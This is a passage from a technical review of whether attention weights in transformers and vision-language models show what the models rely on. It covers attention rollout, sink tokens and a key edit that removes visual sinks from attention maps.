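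The new maps describe a new model, so they do not show what the original LSTM was doing when it attended to punctuation. The original map could accurately show which hidden states the model combined and still mislead readers about which words it relied on. A map can also understate a word's importance, since training can shift weight away from words that a model still uses.

### Which results carry over to transformers

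As Dangal and Shakya note, the 2019 dispute rested largely on classifiers. Some of its conclusions depend on how those classifiers were designed. Shuffling weights is harmless only when the vectors they multiply have similar effects, and in a transformer head with a sink the effects often differ. In the earlier example, the default token adds little to the output but has weight 0.80, while the noun has weight 0.15. Swapping these two weights changes the head's output from (0.29, 0.13) to (2.37, 0.07), making it more than seven times as long.

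The specific correlations and removal rates also don't carry over to a transformer, where many heads add their outputs to a residual stream that already contains information. But the problem of context applies to both architectures, because an LSTM mixes information from different words before its attention layer and a transformer mixes it again in every layer.

In Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary tests on IMDb, imposing equal attention weights lowered F1 by 10.0 points with one LSTM layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. These results illustrate how more mixing of information across tokens can make a model's predictions depend less on its attention weights.

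### Tracing attention back through the layers

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the important word is "key". They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an unknown-word token and recording how much the predicted probability of the right answer changed. The attention weights from [CLS] had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this measure in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

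Their method, attention rollout, estimates how much of each input token reaches a position after several layers. It first averages the attention matrices of the heads in each layer. To allow for the residual stream, it then gives equal weight to the attention matrix $W$ and to the identity matrix $I$, which represents what a position keeps from the previous layer:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

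Each entry of $R$ is a sum over the routes from an input token to a final position, and each route contributes the product of its weights. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out this sum for a two-layer model.

Rollout works differently from a single attention map, but it still assumes that weight measures how much information moves. A default token breaks this assumption. Suppose a causal model has two layers and three tokens: a start marker, "Birds" and "sing". In both layers, the marker attends only to itself, "Birds" gives 0.8 to the marker and 0.2 to itself, and "sing" gives 0.80 to the marker, 0.15 to "Birds" and 0.05 to itself. Then

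$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.075 & 0.525 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.64 & 0.36 & 0 \\ 0.64 & 0.084 & 0.276 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of $A^2$ attributes 64% of the final vector at "sing" to the marker. But suppose the marker's value vector is zero in both layers, and every other value vector equals the residual stream at its position. Then, ignoring feed-forward networks, the marker contributes nothing. "Birds" contributes 23% of what reaches the final position, and "sing" contributes 77%.

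| Calculation for the final position | Marker | "Birds" | "sing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in the last layer | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Rollout | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Marker removed and weights rescaled in each layer, then rollout | – | 61% | 39% |
| Rollout, then marker removed and shares rescaled | – | 23% | 77% |
| Actual contributions in this example | 0% | 23% | 77% |

The result depends heavily on when the marker is removed. Removing it from each layer before the rollout treats every head as if it were fully active, which greatly exaggerates how much "Birds" contributes to "sing". Removing it after the rollout gives the right answer here, because the marker's weight keeps the updates small in both layers. This would give the wrong answer if the marker had a substantial value vector, because its share would then be a real contribution.

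The distortion grows with depth. In a causal model, any share that reaches the marker in a rollout never leaves it. If every later position gives it a weight of $s$ in each of $L$ layers, its share becomes

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^L$$

With $s = 0.8$, this is 64% after two layers and 99.8% after twelve. BERT's [SEP] tokens can have a similar effect, because they attend mostly to [SEP] tokens.

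In Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, where the model had no causal mask, rollout did much better than raw weights. Rollout's correlation with the effect of replacing words rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last. But for a small version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, neither raw weights nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with gradients. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in causal models, and recommend adjusting for how many positions each query can attend to. This would correct for a token being visible to every query, but not for a token having a large weight and a tiny value vector.

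Rollout also cannot show whether a token supports a prediction or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as the explanation implied it would. Often it rose, so the highlighted input had counted against the answer. Across nine explanation methods and six tasks, raw attention was among the worst. Multiplying weights by the length of the input vectors also did badly. Combining weights with gradients, which can be negative, reduced the problem considerably.

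### Replacing attention with a constant average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether pretrained models need their attention weights to vary with the text. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices over many texts and used that average for every input. Each head still moved information between positions, but always in the same proportions. They left the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors.

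Hassid and colleagues applied this to the base and large versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Replacing every attention matrix reduced performance by 8% on average over six tasks. Replacing half of them usually made little or no difference when they chose the heads that seemed to depend least on the input.

Scores differ greatly between tasks, which the average obscures. The table shows scores for RoBERTa-base, including a version in which every attention weight is zero.

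| Task | Original attention | Constant average | All weights zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Logical inference | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Recognising names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

For recognising names, a fixed pattern provides nearly all the benefit of attention, probably because nearby words are often enough. For logical inference, it recovers only 0.03 of the 0.12 that the model loses without attention. The small overall drop therefore partly reflects tasks on which the model can score well with no attention at all. (Hassid and colleagues say that no drop exceeds 20%, but the grammar score in the table falls by about a third.)

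These experiments also bear on default tokens, because about 40% of the constant matrices put most of their weight on [CLS], [SEP] or both. Hassid and colleagues arranged the inputs so that [SEP] was always in the same position, which let the constant matrices keep this weight in place. A head that is usually off therefore stays mostly off. The test can show that the share of weight a head puts on default tokens need not vary from text to text, but not that the model could perform well without that share.

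More accurate models lost more performance when their attention was made constant, so the 8% may understate how much stronger models depend on variable attention. Performance also fell more on predicting hidden words than on the other tasks. In the three base models, log perplexity started at about 2 and rose by 1 to 1.5. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialised training for that task, because log perplexity rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which was trained differently. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, so it also had less performance to lose.

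### Tests on large language models

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where failures were most common, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These averages over heads and layers could hide a few heads that behave differently, but they don't support the idea that the model fails because it overlooks the instruction.

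*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five versions of a text intended to change a model's behaviour. A scrambled version received the most attention, 0.548 on average in the last full-attention layer, but had no effect on behaviour. The only version with an effect received 0.427. The paper concludes that high attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect. The scrambled version is good evidence that it is not sufficient, but the evidence that it is not necessary is weaker because the effective version also received a lot of attention.

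Attention weights can still help predict what a model relies on if researchers calibrate them against interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns to combine the weights of different heads to predict how removing parts of a language model's input affects its output. Its attributions are about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. Averaging the heads would give every head equal influence, including one that mostly attends to a default token. AT2 can learn to discount that head if its weights do not help predict the effects of removal.

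## Reading attention maps over images

People can lay a vision-language model's attention weights over an image as a map. In many models, the brightest patches on the map are sinks, which stay in the same place whatever the question. Some sinks add almost nothing to the output of attention, while others with very similar maps supply most of it. Several methods for improving these models nevertheless treat bright patches as the parts of the image the model used.

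### From an image to a map

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector converts these vectors into image tokens that the language model can use. The language model then processes a single sequence of system instructions, image tokens and the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that many of these studies use, an image becomes 576 tokens.

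An attention map over an image shows the weights that a text token gives to the image tokens, arranged in the layout of the patches. If the text token is "bird", a reader expects the patches that show the bird to be bright.

Some methods crop the most-attended region and show it to the model again at a higher resolution. Others discard image tokens to save computation. *FP-Prune* (2026) describes FastV, which uses attention in early layers to choose which tokens to discard, and warns that keeping the most-attended tokens can leave out useful context elsewhere in the image. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) uses attention to find the image regions behind possible hallucinations, but only attention from heads that locate objects accurately.

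Even without sinks, an attention map would be an imperfect record of which parts of an image the model uses, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. A bright patch marks a vector the language model attended to, but that vector may contain information from other parts of the image.

### Visual sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to a few irrelevant image tokens, mostly in the background. The same tokens receive strong attention whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Their internal vectors have extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533, as does the vector of the start-of-text marker. Kang and colleagues therefore classify an image token as a sink if either entry is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector.

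Blocking attention from the text to these sinks had little effect on performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks also contributed much less than other image tokens by the norm measure, which combines attention weight and vector length.

*VisiPruner* (2025) suggests why blocking is harmless. The model can shift the attention to other tokens. In one example, the visual sinks held 5.3% of the attention, and removing them raised the share held by sinks in the system instructions by 5.1 percentage points.

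Kang and colleagues treat the weight on sinks as a surplus that can be moved to the rest of the image. Their method selects heads that give at least 20% of their weight to the image, with most of that on tokens other than sinks. In these heads, it takes 60% of the weight from every sink, including those in the text, and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on all the benchmarks they tried, for example from 62.0 to 63.5 on one set of questions about images and from 50.0 to 53.7 on another.

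Applying the method to all heads left the model unable to generate answers, and it scored zero on three benchmarks. In at least some heads, then, weight can't be taken from sinks without harming the model. This does not show that the model needs its visual sinks, because the method also takes weight from the start-of-text marker.

More attention to the right place may not help much either. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* applied a similar redistribution to Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention to the object in question at least doubled, but accuracy stayed flat.

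### Sinks that come from the vision encoder

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) viewed some sinks more favourably in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. Typically three to five tokens per image come out of LLaVA's vision encoder with unusually long vectors. The language model gives these tokens about seven times as much attention as it gives ordinary image tokens, and their extreme values are in different entries from those that Kang and colleagues used.

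To find out what these tokens contain, Luo and colleagues passed each image token through the language model without letting it exchange information with other tokens, and recorded the words the model predicted from it. Across 300 images of cats, the encoder's sinks produced many words related to cats, far more than ordinary tokens did.

They also gave the language model either only these sinks or only the remaining image tokens. The model did well on tasks they call global with the sinks alone, and its performance on local tasks improved when the sinks were left out. They counted a task as global if GPT-4o rated its image as simple, even if the question wasn't about the whole scene. The test shows what a model can do when a few sinks are the only image tokens it has, but not whether it relies on them when all the tokens are present.

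Luo and colleagues argue that Kang and colleagues may have mixed up the effects of two kinds of sink. This is possible because the redistribution method detects sinks by extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533, so it would usually treat the encoder's sinks as ordinary tokens. Because the method shares out the freed weight in proportion to existing weights, each of these sinks would get about seven times as much as an average token. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more attention to the encoder's sinks rather than less attention to sinks in general.

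Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, separate the two kinds of sink by origin. V-sinks come from the vision encoder, while L-sinks look ordinary when they enter the language model and develop their extreme values there. Choi and colleagues trained probes on computer-generated scenes to predict the number, size, colour and shape of simple objects. Probes using either kind of sink did better than probes using five random ordinary tokens, and the difference was largest for the number of objects, which no single patch can show.

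To test whether the model uses this information, Choi and colleagues multiplied the keys of V-sinks by one factor and those of all other image tokens by another, one layer at a time. The best settings improved accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points on questions about fine detail and up to 7.1 points on logical reasoning. Every setting reduced accuracy on questions that need only a coarse impression of the image.

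Choi and colleagues conclude that the original balance already suits coarse questions. But the two factors always added up to one, so no setting left both groups of keys at full size. Even equal factors halved the attention scores of all image tokens, which could have caused the drop. The gains are probably too high, because each comes from the best of 11 settings, chosen on the same questions used to measure the gain. When Choi and colleagues instead trained a small network to choose the factors in layer 10, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on one benchmark and 2.1 on another.

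### Finding sinks by their keys

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* examines what makes an image token a sink in ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. Most of the measurements use $V^*$, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large images. A box marks the object each question is about, so the researchers could distinguish justified attention from a sink.

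They averaged the attention that each image token receives over all heads and all tokens of the question. Writing $a_j$ for this average and $n$ for the number of image tokens, token $j$ is a sink if it lies outside the box and

$$n\,r_j \geq 100, \qquad r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{k} a_k}$$

where the sum runs over the image tokens. A sink therefore receives at least 100 times its share under an even spread. For a Qwen3-VL image of about 3,300 tokens, this is 3% of the attention within the image, but for a LLaVA image of 576 tokens it would be 17%.

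In seven of the ten models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. The language model seems to affect this share more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24%, respectively.

This does not contradict Luo and colleagues, whose encoder sinks received on average only about seven times as much attention as ordinary tokens. The average sink would fall far short of the threshold of 100, so the two studies are mostly about different tokens.

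The feature that identified sinks best was the direction of their keys. The researchers call the text position that receives the most attention from the question the text sink. In most of the models it is the first token. They subtracted the mean image key $\bar{k}$ from each image token's key $k_j$ and from the text sink's key $k_t$, and calculated the cosine between the results:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \cos\big(k_j - \bar{k},\; k_t - \bar{k}\big)$$

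In all seven models with sinks, a randomly chosen sink had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen other image token at least 99% of the time. In one Gemma-4 model, the sink had the longer internal vector only 25% of the time; vector length is closer to the measure that Kang and colleagues used. But the cosine could not reliably identify individual sinks in the Gemma-4 models, because many ordinary tokens had higher cosines than the sinks.

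Experiments with the keys show that this direction causes the attention. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. *Beyond the Sink Token* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on keys in four other models. Copying a text sink's key to another token in the prompt greatly increased attention to that token, while copying the sink's value vector made almost no difference.

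### Removing the sinks from the map

The key edit in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* removes only the part of a sink's key that attracts attention. The procedure for each layer and each set of keys is:

1. Scale the text sink's key to length one, which gives a direction $\hat{u}$.
2. Select the image tokens whose cosine $\tilde{c}_j$ is above 0.5.
3. If this selects more than 2% of the image tokens, leave the layer unchanged, because the alignment then belongs to the image as a whole.
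4. Otherwise, move the component of each selected key along $\hat{u}$ to the median $m$ for all image tokens:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m\big)\,\hat{u}$$

The queries and value vectors stay as they were in the layer where the edit takes place.

Suppose the text sink's key is (8, 0), a visual sink's key is (6, 1) and the object's key is (0, 3). For the query (1, 1), the scores are 8, 7 and 3, so the weights are 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. If the median component along $\hat{u}$ is 0.5, the edit changes the visual sink's key to (0.5, 1) and its score to 1.5. The weights become 99.2%, 0.1% and 0.7%. Nearly all the weight removed from the visual sink has gone to the text sink. The object is now the brightest part of the attention map over the image, although its weight has risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

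Four of the models with sinks behaved like this example. The text sink's share of attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the object stayed about the same. The title's "borrowed" refers to this pattern, although softmax would give most of the freed weight to the text sink anyway, because that sink already has the highest weight.

The table shows results for the seven models with sinks. The third column compares the length of the vector that the sinks add with the length of the attention output. The KL divergence measures how much the edit changed the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, and is zero if they did not change. The last column shows how often the most-attended image token was on the object after the edit. Before the edit, it was on the object in at most 1% of images.

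| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Relative length of what sinks add | Accuracy before and after edit | KL divergence | Brightest token on object after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 73%, 73% | 0.004 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 73%, 73% | 0.003 | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 71%, 68% | 0.001 | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 50%, 50% | 0.002 | 16% |
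| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | 68%, 65% | 0.531 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% | 44%, 44% | 0.031 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% | 39%, 36% | 0.132 | 0% |

In the first four models, the edit changed the map greatly but barely affected the answers. The visual sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's. Moving weight from a visual sink to the text sink therefore replaced one small vector with a similar one. These models evidently did not rely on their visual sinks, at least while the weight could go to the text sink instead.

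The cleaned map is easier to read, but if its brightest token falls on the object, that mainly shows that the map is plausible. The sink's key also still has some influence on the map. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary image tokens also have a component along that key, and that increasing a positive component raises attention to the token on average. Differences in brightness between ordinary tokens can therefore partly reflect their components along the sink's key instead of their relevance to the question.

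### The exception of Gemma-4

The maps of the Gemma-4 models look much like the others. Sinks received 80% of the attention within the image in Gemma-4-E2B and 77% in Pixtral-12B. But Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and their contribution to the attention output is at least as long as the entire output. It can be longer because the contributions of other tokens partly cancel it. Removing the sinks' contribution in Gemma-4-E2B left a vector almost at right angles to the original output, with a cosine of 0.02. Removing it in Pixtral changed the output's direction only slightly, with a cosine of 0.98.

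*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* argues that Gemma-4 uses image tokens as sinks when it can't attend to its text sink. Most of its layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. When a large image sits between the start of the prompt and the question, the text sink falls outside that window. The image sinks appear only in the sliding-window layers, and no image token takes a large share of attention in the layers that can attend to the whole prompt.

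To test this, the researchers reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted in the window. In the sliding-window layers, the share of the question's attention going to the text before the image then rose to 37–49%, and the image's share fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. This supports the explanation, but the smaller image was also coarser, and most of the attention that moved to the text did not go to the text sink. Widening the window without changing the image would be a cleaner test.

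The evidence that Gemma-4's answers depend on these sinks is less clear than the evidence about the attention output. On $V^*$, accuracy fell by at most three points, no more than in InternVL3.5-8B, although the probabilities changed much more, especially in Gemma-4-12B. On another benchmark, the KL divergence was at most 0.002 in all three models, but Gemma-4-E4B lost four points of accuracy. The edit also left most of the attention on the sinks, so it was a weak test of what happens without them. It is also not known what information, if any, the sinks supply. Replacing their value vectors with those from another image, as Fesser and colleagues did for broadcast sinks in vision transformers, would show whether their content matters.

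Still, the contrast with Pixtral shows that a bright background patch doesn't always mean the same thing. Patches that receive nearly the same share of attention can dominate the layer's output or barely affect it, depending on their value vectors.

### The cost of misreading a map

A sink can cause harm outside the model even if the model itself ignores it. The same study measured this by using attention maps to choose where to zoom in on an image. When a model became uncertain about its next token while reasoning about a question, the method cropped the most-attended window from the original image, a third of the image's width and height, and inserted the crop into the reasoning. The key edit applied only to a separate pass that produced the map, so the model that wrote the answer was unmodified.

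*SAGE* (2026) found that attention maps from early and final layers highlight nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while the regions highlighted in middle layers change with it. The cropping method therefore uses attention from two layers near the middle.

The next table compares crops from the raw and cleaned maps in the four models where the edit removed strong sinks. Accuracy gains are in percentage points relative to no crop, averaged over four benchmarks.

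| Model | Crop on object, raw map | Crop on object, cleaned map | Gain, raw map | Gain, cleaned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22% | 90% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8% | 89% | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80% | 88% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13% | 38% | 1.0 | 3.8 |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, zooming in on the brightest region of the raw map did not help on average, while zooming in with a cleaned map did. In the three models without strong sinks, the two maps chose nearly the same crops and produced similar gains, so the sinks probably caused the difference. However, cleaning the map improved the location of the crops much more than it improved accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B on $V^*$, it raised the share of crops on the object from 22% to 90%, but raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, or three questions out of 191. The model had already received those images at full resolution, so a correct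 crop added little.

Deleting bright tokens from the map is a poor substitute for the key edit. Setting every image token above 100 times the even share to zero left the brightest remaining token on the object in 17% to 20% of images for the two larger Qwen3-VL models and InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 39% to 66% after the key edit. In the models without strong sinks, 25% to 86% of the deleted tokens were on the object, so the deletion made the map worse.

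Sinks affect some uses of an attention map more than others. *OccamToken* (2026) argues that they interfere with pruning because they absorb attention and leave only small differences between the other tokens' scores. But a method that keeps a fixed number of top-ranked tokens depends on the order of the scores, and a few sinks take up only a few places. In Qwen3-VL-8B, keeping the most-attended half or quarter of the image tokens from layer 20 onwards gave the same 73% accuracy with the raw map as with the cleaned one. Cropping is more vulnerable because a single sink can determine which region the method selects.
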